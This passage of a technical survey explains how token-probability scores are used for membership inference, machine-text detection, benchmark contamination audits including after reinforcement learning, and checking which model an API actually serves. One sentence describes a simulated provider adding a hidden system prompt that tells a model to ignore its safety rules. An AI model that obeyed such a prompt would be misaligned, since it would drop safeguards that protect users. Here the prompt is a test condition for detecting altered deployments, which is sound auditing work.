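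Length may also contribute. If a program divides the average loss per token by the compressed size of the whole text, a short text gets a higher score than a long one in the same style. The continuations had at most 200 tokens, while MIMIR's texts can have 200 words, which is usually more than 200 tokens. Differences in length could also explain why zlib's AUROC on GPT-4's texts varies so much in the other study. With the Llama stand-in, it was 0.124 on abstracts and 0.980 on Wikipedia-style articles, a range that cancellation alone cannot produce. Neither study tests this explanation, but repeating the comparisons with texts cut to equal length would.

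### Learning the score from examples

All these methods combine the token probabilities using a rule fixed in advance. Likelihood-array regression (LAR), which Sun and Cai published in August 2026, learns the rule from labelled texts. It scores every token several times with different amounts of context. For the fifth token, it finds the probability given all four preceding tokens, then given only the last three, the last two and the last one. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 combinations of token and context.

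For each combination, LAR records five numbers:

- the log-probability of the token
- how much the context raises that log-probability above its value at the very start of a text
- both of these again, standardised by what the model expected at that position
- how quickly the standardised log-probability changes as the context grows.

LAR then places the results on a common scale of 24 context lengths to compare long and short texts. A logistic regression learns how much weight to give each result, depending on the length of the context and the token's position in the text. LAR-1, the simpler version, adds up the weighted results. LAR-2 also uses products of pairs of results for the same token, so it can distinguish a token that is surprising in every context from one that becomes predictable once the context includes the whole paragraph.

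Sun and Cai tried five scoring models on each task. The AUROCs of the two versions ranged from 0.914 to 0.983 on membership and from 0.985 to 0.996 on detection. ReCaLL, the best competing method on membership, ranged from 0.765 to 0.871.

The membership result is much weaker evidence than it looks because its 861 members and 789 non-members, drawn from WikiMIA, differ in date. At a false-positive rate of 5%, LAR-2 identified between 74.9% and 93.1% of the members, depending on the scoring model. Even the highest figure is below the 94.7% that Das and colleagues reached without using the target model, though they may not have used exactly the same excerpts.

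LAR is especially likely to pick up such differences, because it is trained on the labels and will use anything that predicts them. A token's probability given only the word before it depends mostly on how common that pair of words is, and its probability at the start of a text is close to a plain word frequency. With Pythia-1B as the target, LAR-2 scored 0.893 using only full-context probabilities, 0.952 using only the shorter contexts, and no higher using both. The shorter contexts may contain real traces of training, but they would also help a regression detect the vocabulary of 2023. Testing LAR on a random split, such as the one Wang and colleagues built from Pythia's training order, would show how much of the score remains without such differences.

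The detection experiment has a better design. GPT-4o continued the first 120 tokens of 600 human-written stories, news articles, essays and reviews. Sun and Cai cut each continuation and its human counterpart to the same length and kept each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LAR-2 detected between 83.3% and 96.3% of the machine texts. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash as generators, the AUROCs were between 0.978 and 0.996. But Sun and Cai trained a new regression for each generator, so a fair comparison is with other trained classifiers. One of these, StatDetectLLM, scored 0.980 on the GPT-4o texts after training on an outside collection.

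To find out how much of LAR's advantage came from having labels, Sun and Cai trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same texts, using twelve summaries of the full-context scores. Its AUROCs on detection were between 0.792 and 0.875, so the labels alone do not explain the result. LAR also needs few labels for detection. With 100 labelled texts, LAR-1 had a median AUROC of 0.956, while LAR-2, the better version for membership, reached only 0.714 on WikiMIA.

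Although both tasks use the same measurements, the regression learned different weights for each. The products in LAR-2 improved membership scores by 0.023 to 0.039 but made almost no difference to detection. Someone building a method can therefore reuse the measurements but should expect to train a separate model for each task.

### Ruling out the other explanation

Because the tasks overlap, an idea that works for one is worth trying on the other when building methods. The overlap also means that an auditor has at least two possible explanations for a suspiciously predictable text, and a better score of the same kind may not tell them apart. In the tests on GPT-Neo, machine text misled Min-K%++ more easily than it misled plain loss.

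Dates can sometimes settle the question. A newspaper article printed before the first capable language models existed was not written by one, so the auditor only has to decide between training and ordinary predictability. The target cannot have trained on a text written after its training ended, though it may have trained on an earlier draft or a source that the text quotes. The hard cases are recent web pages that could be both machine-written and part of the training data. For these, the auditor can set the cut-off using machine-written texts of the same kind, including some from the target itself, that the developer certainly did not train on. This would reduce false accusations, but it would also miss many texts that were in the training data, since the target's own text can score higher than text it did train on.

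## How is scoring used to check whether a benchmark leaked into training?

An auditor checking a benchmark mostly wants to know how much training on its questions raised the model's benchmark score, whereas a publisher with one suspect article wants to know whether a developer trained on it. A single question may be only a few dozen tokens long and so gives little evidence, but the auditor can pool evidence from the whole published list, which often has a thousand questions or more.

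*Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes four forms in which a benchmark can enter the training data: the test question itself, a paraphrase, the document the question came from, and later discussion of the benchmark. Each can raise scores by a different amount. The paper also cites Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz, who separated memorising a question from exploiting it. If a model has memorised a question's wording but still answers it wrongly, a membership test would correctly flag the question, but the memorisation has not raised the benchmark score.

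### Scoring questions under a reference model

The simplest design applies the reference correction from membership tests to every question, with the sign reversed so that a higher score suggests the target was trained on that question. The average over the benchmark can also be positive just because the target is the better model, so the auditor needs similar questions that the developer cannot have used, and compares the two averages.

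Suppose the average score is 0.05 higher on benchmark questions than on unused ones, and scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference of 0.05 is too small to detect from a single question. With 1,000 questions in each group, it is 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would make the benchmark average higher by at least this much about 1.3% of the time. But a slight difference in style between the two groups could have the same effect.

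*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests a pooled method called LLM Dataset Inference. The method combines several scores from the target model, including perplexity and the zlib ratio, and checks whether the suspect questions look more like training data than the unused ones do. On samples from four parts of the Pile, with Pythia models as targets, it was correct in 28 of 32 cases and produced no false positives.

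It did worse on OLMo 2, a model with public training data. OLMo 2's developers had used the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, but not those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. The method used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison group and flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, so six of its nine positive results were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty or construction. The usual worry about a leaderboard is that the test questions leaked into training. The setup doesn't address this, because developers may train on a benchmark's training questions, which then cannot serve as the unused comparison group.

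Two other methods try to work without unused questions. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial ones, but when its generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, a classifier could easily tell the generated text from real text. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 23 when the generator had nearly all the data. CoDeC places another question from the same benchmark before each question and counts how often this lowers the question's log-likelihood. An added example usually raises the log-likelihood when the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, so a high count suggests that the model has seen the benchmark. In the Pythia test, CoDeC flagged every training sample but also every held-out one. Across all their experiments, Zarzecki and colleagues counted 201 correct outcomes out of 335.

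### Comparing questions with their paraphrases

An auditor who has no unused questions can reword the benchmark's questions instead. The likelihood version of this test uses the same calculation as Neighborhood and DetectGPT, with the paraphrases as the altered copies. But a language model usually writes the paraphrases, and machine-written text is more predictable, which can cancel the small advantage that training gave the original wording.

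*PaCoST* (2024) compares confidence instead. A model rewords each question without changing the answer, and a paired significance test checks whether the target is more confident on the originals. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses a still simpler measure, the difference in the share of correct answers.

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model answers 80 correctly only in the original wording and 50 correctly only in the paraphrase. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail the original and then get the paraphrase right, which memorising the original cannot explain. So only the excess of 30 questions, or 3 percentage points, could be evidence of contamination, rather than all 80. Poor paraphrases could also produce that excess.

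Good paraphrases are hard to make automatically. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a small model had up to three attempts to paraphrase each of 200 questions. A paraphrase had to keep the answer, avoid reusing too much of the original wording, and pass a check by two other models that the meaning was the same. The small model produced an acceptable paraphrase for only 138 questions. Even with perfect paraphrases, a gap of zero would not rule out contamination, because a model that learned the solution to a question can answer it in any wording.

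### ConStat and matched benchmarks

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar material predicts, whatever the cause.

To make that prediction, they run a set of reference models on both the original benchmark and a similar one. They match the two sets of scores by rank, so the third-best score on one corresponds to the third-best on the other, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. The estimated inflation of a target M is

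δ = (score of M on the original) − H(score of M on the similar benchmark)

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the original, which is harder. The model actually scores 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the raw scores would give only 12 points. They calculate a p-value by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the reference models.

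ConStat uses reference models' answers to measure how hard each benchmark is, whereas a membership test uses a reference model's probabilities to measure how predictable a text is. Because ConStat needs no likelihoods, an auditor can test a model through an API that returns only text, and differences between tokenizers don't matter. The test also doesn't depend on how training changed token probabilities, and its result is in the same units as leaderboard scores. However, it cannot identify the leaked questions or prove that any text was in the training data.

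The meaning of a gap depends on the similar benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds:

| Similar benchmark | What a gap suggests | Largest significant gap among the reference models |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording | None |
| New questions in the same style, written by GPT-4 Turbo | The model does better on published questions than on new ones | Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K: 8 points, out of a score of 39% |
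| Another benchmark of the same skill | The ability does not carry over, or the formats differ | Phi-2 on GSM8K: 39 points |

A leak probably doesn't explain the Phi-2 result. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the other benchmark, MathQA, requires the answer in a single token. Dekoninck and colleagues think the single-token format puts small models trained for reasoning at a disadvantage.

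The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models fine-tuned on half of a benchmark or on rewordings of that half. Using new questions, ConStat detected 98.4% of them. Min-K% detected 70.5%, and a score that uses a reference model detected 68.9%, even though both had cut-offs tuned on questions known to be unused in training. Because all 61 models were contaminated, these figures measure power and not the false-positive rate. ConStat's estimates of how much the leak inflated scores closely matched the score gap between the leaked and unleaked halves, with an r² of 0.94.

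If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat measures only the target's excess over them. Questions written by GPT-4 Turbo are probably easier for it than for other models, so the test with new questions is unreliable for that model. A gap can also arise without any training on the test. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 had GSM8K scores inflated by about 7 points. Dekoninck and colleagues say this could come from selection, since people had submitted thousands of models and often tuned them by their benchmark scores. Such inflation gives a buyer reason to discount the score, but it would not justify accusing the developer of training on the questions.

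Inflated scores do less harm when users only want to rank models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared rankings based on original questions with rankings based on paraphrases and found few changes. If every model gains five points, the order stays the same. But someone deciding whether a model is accurate enough for a job needs to know its true accuracy, and neither the ranking nor ConStat would reveal inflation that all models share.

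### Why reinforcement learning breaks the likelihood signal

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raise the probability of given texts. Many developers then train their models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which works differently. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks whether each final result is correct. In a common version called GRPO, each answer then gets a weight:

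weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 each, the correct ones get a weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. The model wrote all of these tokens itself. The benchmark supplied only the question and the final result, so training does not directly raise the probability of the question's wording or its published solution.

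Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training on one model, Qwen2-7B, with 64 competition maths problems as members and 64 as non-members. They scored the published solutions under the model. Before training, the loss attack had an AUROC of 0.491. This rose to 0.661 after one pass of SFT and 0.908 after two, but was 0.493 and 0.494 at the matching points in RLVR.

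By the later checkpoint, RLVR had raised the average surprisal of the solutions by 0.56 per token for both members and non-members. Accuracy on the members rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the non-members fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap grew to 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9. In this small experiment, training on the questions gave the model an accuracy advantage on them that the loss attack could not detect.

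### Self-Critique

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of leaks in this phase. Its benchmark, RL-MIA, adds known test questions to the reinforcement learning data and keeps comparable ones out. The questions are the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and two sets of generated logic puzzles, Knights and Knaves and SAT (unrelated to the school exam). For each AIME year, 15 of the 30 problems went into a collection of about 46,000 others. For each puzzle set, 50 of the 100 puzzles went in. The model trained on each leaked question two or three times.

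Their detector, Self-Critique, relies on a side effect of reinforcement learning called policy collapse, in which a model settles on one way of solving a problem. The auditor asks the model for an answer, always taking the most probable token, and records the entropy at each position. The auditor then shows the model its answer, asks for a different line of reasoning, and records the entropies again. If E₁ and E₂ are the two lists of entropies,

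Self-Critique score = cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (shorter length / longer length)

after adding zeros to the end of the shorter list. A high score suggests that the model could not leave its first path, which is evidence of a leak. Suppose the first answer has entropies of 0, 2, 0 and 1. If the second has 0, 2 and 0, the cosine similarity is 0.89 and the length ratio 0.75, for a score of 0.67. If the second has 1, 0 and 2, the score is 0.

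The test depends on showing the model its first answer. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unusual solution without showing it, detection fell to about chance. The test needs no reference model, and it works nearly as well with the top 3 token probabilities at each position as with the top 50. On AIME 2025, the AUROC was 0.702 with the top 3 and 0.716 with the top 50.

They adapted the likelihood tests to score the model's own answers. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

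| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| CDD (similarity of repeated answers) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Entropy-Noise (ReCaLL's prefix, with entropy) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
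| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique averaged 0.64, while ReCaLL, again the best older method, averaged 0.54. Self-Critique also outperformed likelihood tests for two other models and three reinforcement learning algorithms, but the samples are small. With 15 problems in each group, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. On SAT, Tao and colleagues give 95% intervals of 0.56 to 0.76 for Self-Critique and 0.51 to 0.72 for ReCaLL.

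Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.31 on SAT, well below chance. Reversing its sign would give 0.69, slightly better than Self-Critique, so some likelihood signal can remain after reinforcement learning. But an auditor could not have known whether high or low scores indicated contamination, and on DeepSeek-Math the same test had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance.

A new leak is harder to detect when the model has already been exposed to the benchmark. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on half of GSM8K's test questions, which were probably in many models' pre-training data. Self-Critique had an AUROC of 0.59 on the whole test. Its AUROC was 0.88 on the tenth of the questions with the weakest sign of earlier exposure, as measured by a perplexity-based score, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth.

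### Later tests for this phase

A reference model can still help if the auditor uses it to compare behaviour. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with its checkpoint from before RLVR. The method, DIBA, samples answers to each question from both models and measures how often each model succeeds and how far the new model's token probabilities have moved. A classifier trained on labelled questions then combines these measurements.

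DIBA's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84 in four training runs, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the likelihood scores, including those corrected with the earlier checkpoint. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA identified 7% to 15% of the members. It performed close to chance on questions that both models always answered correctly, because RLVR barely changes the model when every answer earns the same reward. This weakness is less serious for a benchmark audit, since training on a question that the model already answers reliably barely raises the model's score.

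*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) samples several answers to a question and measures how many edits it takes to turn one into another. Answers to training questions should form tighter clusters. The method doesn't need probabilities or an earlier checkpoint.

Self-Critique did not work consistently when *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three released models that other groups had trained with public reinforcement learning data. *LaRA*'s own method, which needs the model's weights, removes key information from a question and compares the resulting change in the model's internal activations with the change for similar questions.

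| Test | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The AUROC of 0.73 for perplexity is surprising after the near-chance results in controlled experiments, but the choice of questions may explain it. For each model, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from its training data with 30 problems from AIME 2026, using the same AIME problems for every model. The two groups therefore differ in source as well as in whether the model trained on them, which could have raised or lowered any figure in the table. None of the three tests worked well on all three models.

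### What can developers and outsiders establish?

A developer can search the training data directly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on two NVIDIA models, describes a search of their post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. A program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and compares it with every benchmark question, and a language model then judges the closest matches. This is meant to catch paraphrases and translations that a search for identical strings would miss. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6%. Of the removed samples, 5,878 were in the reinforcement learning data, where a later likelihood test would probably have missed them. The search did not cover pre-training data, and outsiders have to trust the developer's account.

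An outsider can show that a model does worse on new questions than its published score and the results of other models predict. This gap is good evidence that the published score is inflated, provided the new questions test the same skill in the same format. Showing that the developer trained on the test questions requires more evidence, such as a clear difference in likelihood between the test questions and comparable questions that were certainly not used in training. A positive result from the shuffled-order test, which compares the likelihood of the questions in their published order with their likelihood in random orders, would also serve.

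A negative likelihood result is weak evidence that a model is clean. LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues tested. They still infer from a negative result that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training questions, but a test that missed MedQA so consistently can't support that conclusion. It is even harder to show that a reasoning model is clean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that contamination visible after supervised fine-tuning becomes harder to detect after later training, while the score inflation largely remains. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of the training data more reliable than any statistical test they tried for supporting claims that a benchmark is clean.

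## How can scoring show which model an API is serving?

A contamination test is of little use if the auditor is testing the wrong model, and an API customer usually has to trust the provider about which model is answering. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might lie because secretly serving a cheaper model cuts its costs. If the claimed model's weights are public, the auditor can score the API's text under a genuine copy to check whether that copy could plausibly have generated it.

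Most endpoints return only text, but an API that also returns log-probabilities is much easier to check. With log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

### Comparing responses without scoring them

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no probabilities. It compares several API responses to each prompt with several from the genuine model. If the similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they match, the test statistic is

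distance = average similarity within the API's sample + average similarity within the genuine sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two genuine responses match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two API responses match at 26, and a genuine response and an API response match at 21. The distance is 20 + 26 − 2 × 21 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 4 is unusual, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time.

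This test needs only samples, so the reference can also be the official API of a closed model, or the same API a month earlier. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove Perplexity had swapped the model. Unusual sampling settings can also produce a large distance, and Perplexity's responses looked less varied than the genuine model's.

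### Ranking each response among local ones

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues does use the reference model's probabilities. In their experiments, it works as follows:

1. The auditor draws 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each one to the API once.
2. The local copy of the claimed model writes 100 responses to each prompt, with the same temperature (0.5) and the same limit of 30 tokens.
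3. The auditor scores all 101 responses to a prompt under the local copy, using average log-rank.
4. The API's response gets a rank r = (number of local responses with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100, where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The random number breaks ties, which are common because a model at a low temperature often repeats the same short answer. If 37 local responses score lower and 20 score the same, r falls at random between 0.37 and 0.57. Without this step, even an honest provider's ranks would bunch at a few values.

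For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n ranks and compares the i-th smallest, r_(i), with its position in a perfectly even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A provider with ranks of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 has an ω² of 0.02, while a second provider with ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has an ω² of 0.61. The cut-off at a 5% false-positive rate is about 0.46, so the test would flag the second provider.

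Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank from a list of scores used to detect machine-written text. The others included log-likelihood, rank, entropy and the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, which an earlier paper had proposed for that purpose.

To compare tests, they simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model. They plotted each test's power against that share and measured the area under the curve, called the *power AUC*. A test that learned nothing would still flag 5% of providers, for an area of 0.05, and a perfect test would come close to 1. The altered models here are quantised to 4 or 8 bits:

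| Altered model | Rank test | String test (Model Equality Testing) | Log-rank scores pooled over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

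On 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, the rank test did no better than guessing. The last column shows a test that uses the same log-rank scores but pools them across prompts, then compares the API's scores with the local copy's. This test probably does much worse than the rank test because some prompts have far more predictable answers than others, and that variation hides a small difference between models. The rank test removes the variation by ranking each response only against other answers to the same prompt.

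The rank test's lead over the string test depends on the prompts. With programming tasks, the string test did better on 4-bit Gemma, scoring 0.170 to the rank test's 0.136. Both tests easily detect larger changes. When the simulated provider added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test's power AUC was between 0.858 and 0.895 and the string test's was between 0.753 and 0.816.

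The two tests gave very different results for one real provider. The string test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The string test's rate was so high because each response was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character one position to the left, so the characters no longer matched. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the string test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

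### Honest providers don't all serve a model the same way

The rank test also reacts when a provider changes the temperature or top-p, which removes the least probable tokens before sampling. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a customer who asks for a temperature of 0.5 should get it. But an auditor who only wants to know which model is answering would wrongly accuse a provider that had changed only a setting of substituting another model.

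Providers choose many such settings, often without documenting them. They may penalise repeated words or put a default system prompt before the user's question. The null hypothesis is then that the claimed model wrote these responses under at least one legitimate configuration, which makes it a composite hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used a small version of this idea when they flagged a Llama endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights.

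Detection gets harder as the number of configurations an honest provider might use grows. Suppose an honest provider's test statistic exceeds 4 only 5% of the time under one configuration, and exceeds 9 only 5% of the time under another. The auditor doesn't know which configuration the provider runs, so it has to use 9 as the cut-off for everyone. A test whose statistic varies widely between configurations therefore needs a cut-off so high that it may never detect a substituted model.

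### How API-TAIL works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this composite null, aimed at providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The test is based on the idea that an honest setting shifts the scores of all responses together, while partial substitution leaves a few responses with scores that are unusual under any setting.

The auditor sends N different prompts to the API, gets one response to each, and scores every response under the genuine copy at a temperature T. The score uses the same surprisal s_t, entropy H_t and standard deviation σ_t as Fast-DetectGPT, here computed at temperature T:

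z(T) = Σ (s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σ σ_t²(T))

A response that the copy generated at temperature T has an expected z of about 0. A high z means that the response's tokens are more surprising than those the copy would typically generate.

Next, the auditor estimates the provider's temperature from the responses. A program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the N scores closest to zero.

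This step can reveal a substitute that would otherwise go undetected. In the earlier example, the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at each of 100 positions. An honest provider running it at a temperature of 0.5 would pick them about 91%, 7% and 2% of the time, while a substitute might pick them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Scored at a temperature of 1, the honest responses average −4.5 and the substitute's average 0, so the substitute's look ordinary. Scored at 0.5, the honest responses average 0 and the substitute's average +7.7.

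Finally, the auditor counts the responses that are still too surprising at the fitted temperature T̂:

K = number of responses with z(T̂) > 3

To set the cut-off, the auditor runs the local copy under each legitimate configuration in a pool, simulates many honest audits, and finds the 95th percentile of K for each configuration. The cut-off is the largest of these percentiles, and the test flags the provider if K exceeds it. The pools contained 16 to 19 configurations, including several temperatures, a default system prompt, lower numerical precision and five combinations of penalties.

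If z followed a normal distribution exactly, an average of about 0.3 out of every 200 honest responses would score above 3. The actual cut-offs were between 5 and 8, because adjusting the temperature can't reproduce the effect of every setting. For example, a penalty on repeated words makes improbable tokens more likely only where the model would naturally have repeated a word.

The rule used to fit the temperature also affects the cut-off. Maximum likelihood, the usual rule, here gives more weight to responses whose surprisal varies more. Mei and colleagues weight every response equally because they count responses afterwards. The two rules give nearly the same temperature, but on long responses from one model, maximum likelihood needed a cut-off of 10 and equal weighting needed 5, a difference that changed power by 0.63.

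### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. They used either responses of at most 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, or responses of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. In simulated audits of 200 requests, the test flagged each of these endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But they classed the endpoints as honest based only on the providers' own descriptions and a short check that the endpoints applied the temperature setting. If one of the endpoints was secretly mixing in another model, its low flag rate would be a failure of the test.

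To measure power, they mixed real API responses from cheaper models with genuine responses that they generated themselves. The table shows the power when a tenth of 200 requests went to the substitute:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company's servers | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
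| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. On short Qwen responses the cut-off is 7, so at least 8 responses have to score above 3. Only about 20 of the 200 responses come from the substitute, so roughly two in five of those must be very unusual for the claimed model. A closely related model often doesn't produce anything that unusual in 30 tokens.

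Sending more requests usually increases the test's power. Going from 200 to 400 requests raised power against the previous release on another company's servers from 0.33 to 0.62 for short responses and from 0.69 to 0.93 for long ones. It made no difference for long responses from the developer's own platform, where power never exceeded 0.07, even when the substitute answered a quarter of all requests.

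The same release was detectable on another company's servers, so the cause is probably the way the developer's platform serves it. API-TAIL counts only responses that are too surprising. If the platform's default settings make the old model's text more predictable, few of its responses would reach 3, however many the provider mixed in. A customer could test 400 responses from such a provider and almost always fail to detect the old model.

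Very high rates of substitution could also cause problems, because the fitted temperature depends on the substitute's responses too. On short Qwen responses, sending a tenth of requests to the substitute raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567. If nearly every response came from the substitute, the fit would centre the scores on the substitute. Mei and colleagues tested rates of up to 25%.

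The result also depends on what the auditor puts in the pool. Mei and colleagues found that the developer of Qwen penalizes repeated words at its own endpoint. When they removed the penalties from the pool, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits on short responses. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits on short responses and 99% on long ones, even though the pool contained a default system prompt.

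An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Because the scoring happens locally, the auditor has the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For long Qwen responses, using only the 20 most probable tokens cut power from 0.69 to 0.08. The tokens that reveal a substitute are often ranked very low by the claimed model.

### One score read from opposite ends

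At a temperature of 1, API-TAIL's z is the Fast-DetectGPT score with its sign reversed, because it subtracts the entropy from the surprisal instead of the other way round. If d is the Fast-DetectGPT score with a single model in both of its roles, then

z(1) = −d

A response with a z of 3.5 therefore has a d of −3.5. A teacher looking for machine-written essays flags a high d, but an API auditor flags a low one, because the claimed model would not have generated so many surprising tokens. Fast-DetectGPT, running on the claimed model, would rate the responses that most strongly suggest a substitute as the most human.

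In an API audit, the scoring model is the claimed model, so an honest provider should average a score of 0 once the temperature is right. A score of 0 has no special meaning for the teacher.

### Are the older tests really powerless?

In the comparison by Mei and colleagues, adapted versions of the rank test and the string test both had zero power against a 10% substitution on short responses. The string test used two API responses per prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues had used ten on average. Both tests also had to use the cut-off for the whole pool of legitimate configurations. In a separate check with ten responses per prompt, the string test still had zero power against two substitutes at rates of up to 25%.

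The composite cut-off is probably the main reason. The older tests react to any difference from one fixed configuration, so a cut-off that tolerates several temperatures and penalties makes a substitute hard to detect. API-TAIL had the same weakness when T was fixed at 1 instead of fitted, and its power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of claimed model and response length. The comparison is good evidence that widening an old test's cut-off is not enough when the settings are unknown. It doesn't show that the rank test is weak when the auditor knows the provider's settings, the case it was designed for.

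Changing the score can also make a test less sensitive to settings. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, ran a rank test on open models with two kinds of score. When the score was the average log-likelihood under the claimed model, the test rejected every session in which the temperature had been changed. When the score came from a classifier trained to recognise which model wrote a text, the test rejected between 0% and 14% of the time when the claimed model was served with a different temperature, top-p, system prompt or precision. Likelihood is therefore the better choice when the contract specifies the exact configuration, and a classifier is better when the customer only cares which model answers.

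### When the weights are secret

An auditor has no copy of a closed model to score with, but can still compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's official API. Tian found that this comparison fails when the reseller's responses come from long conversations and the official ones come from new conversations. A model's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the string test rejected the correct model in 55% to 100% of repetitions for each of the nine models studied.

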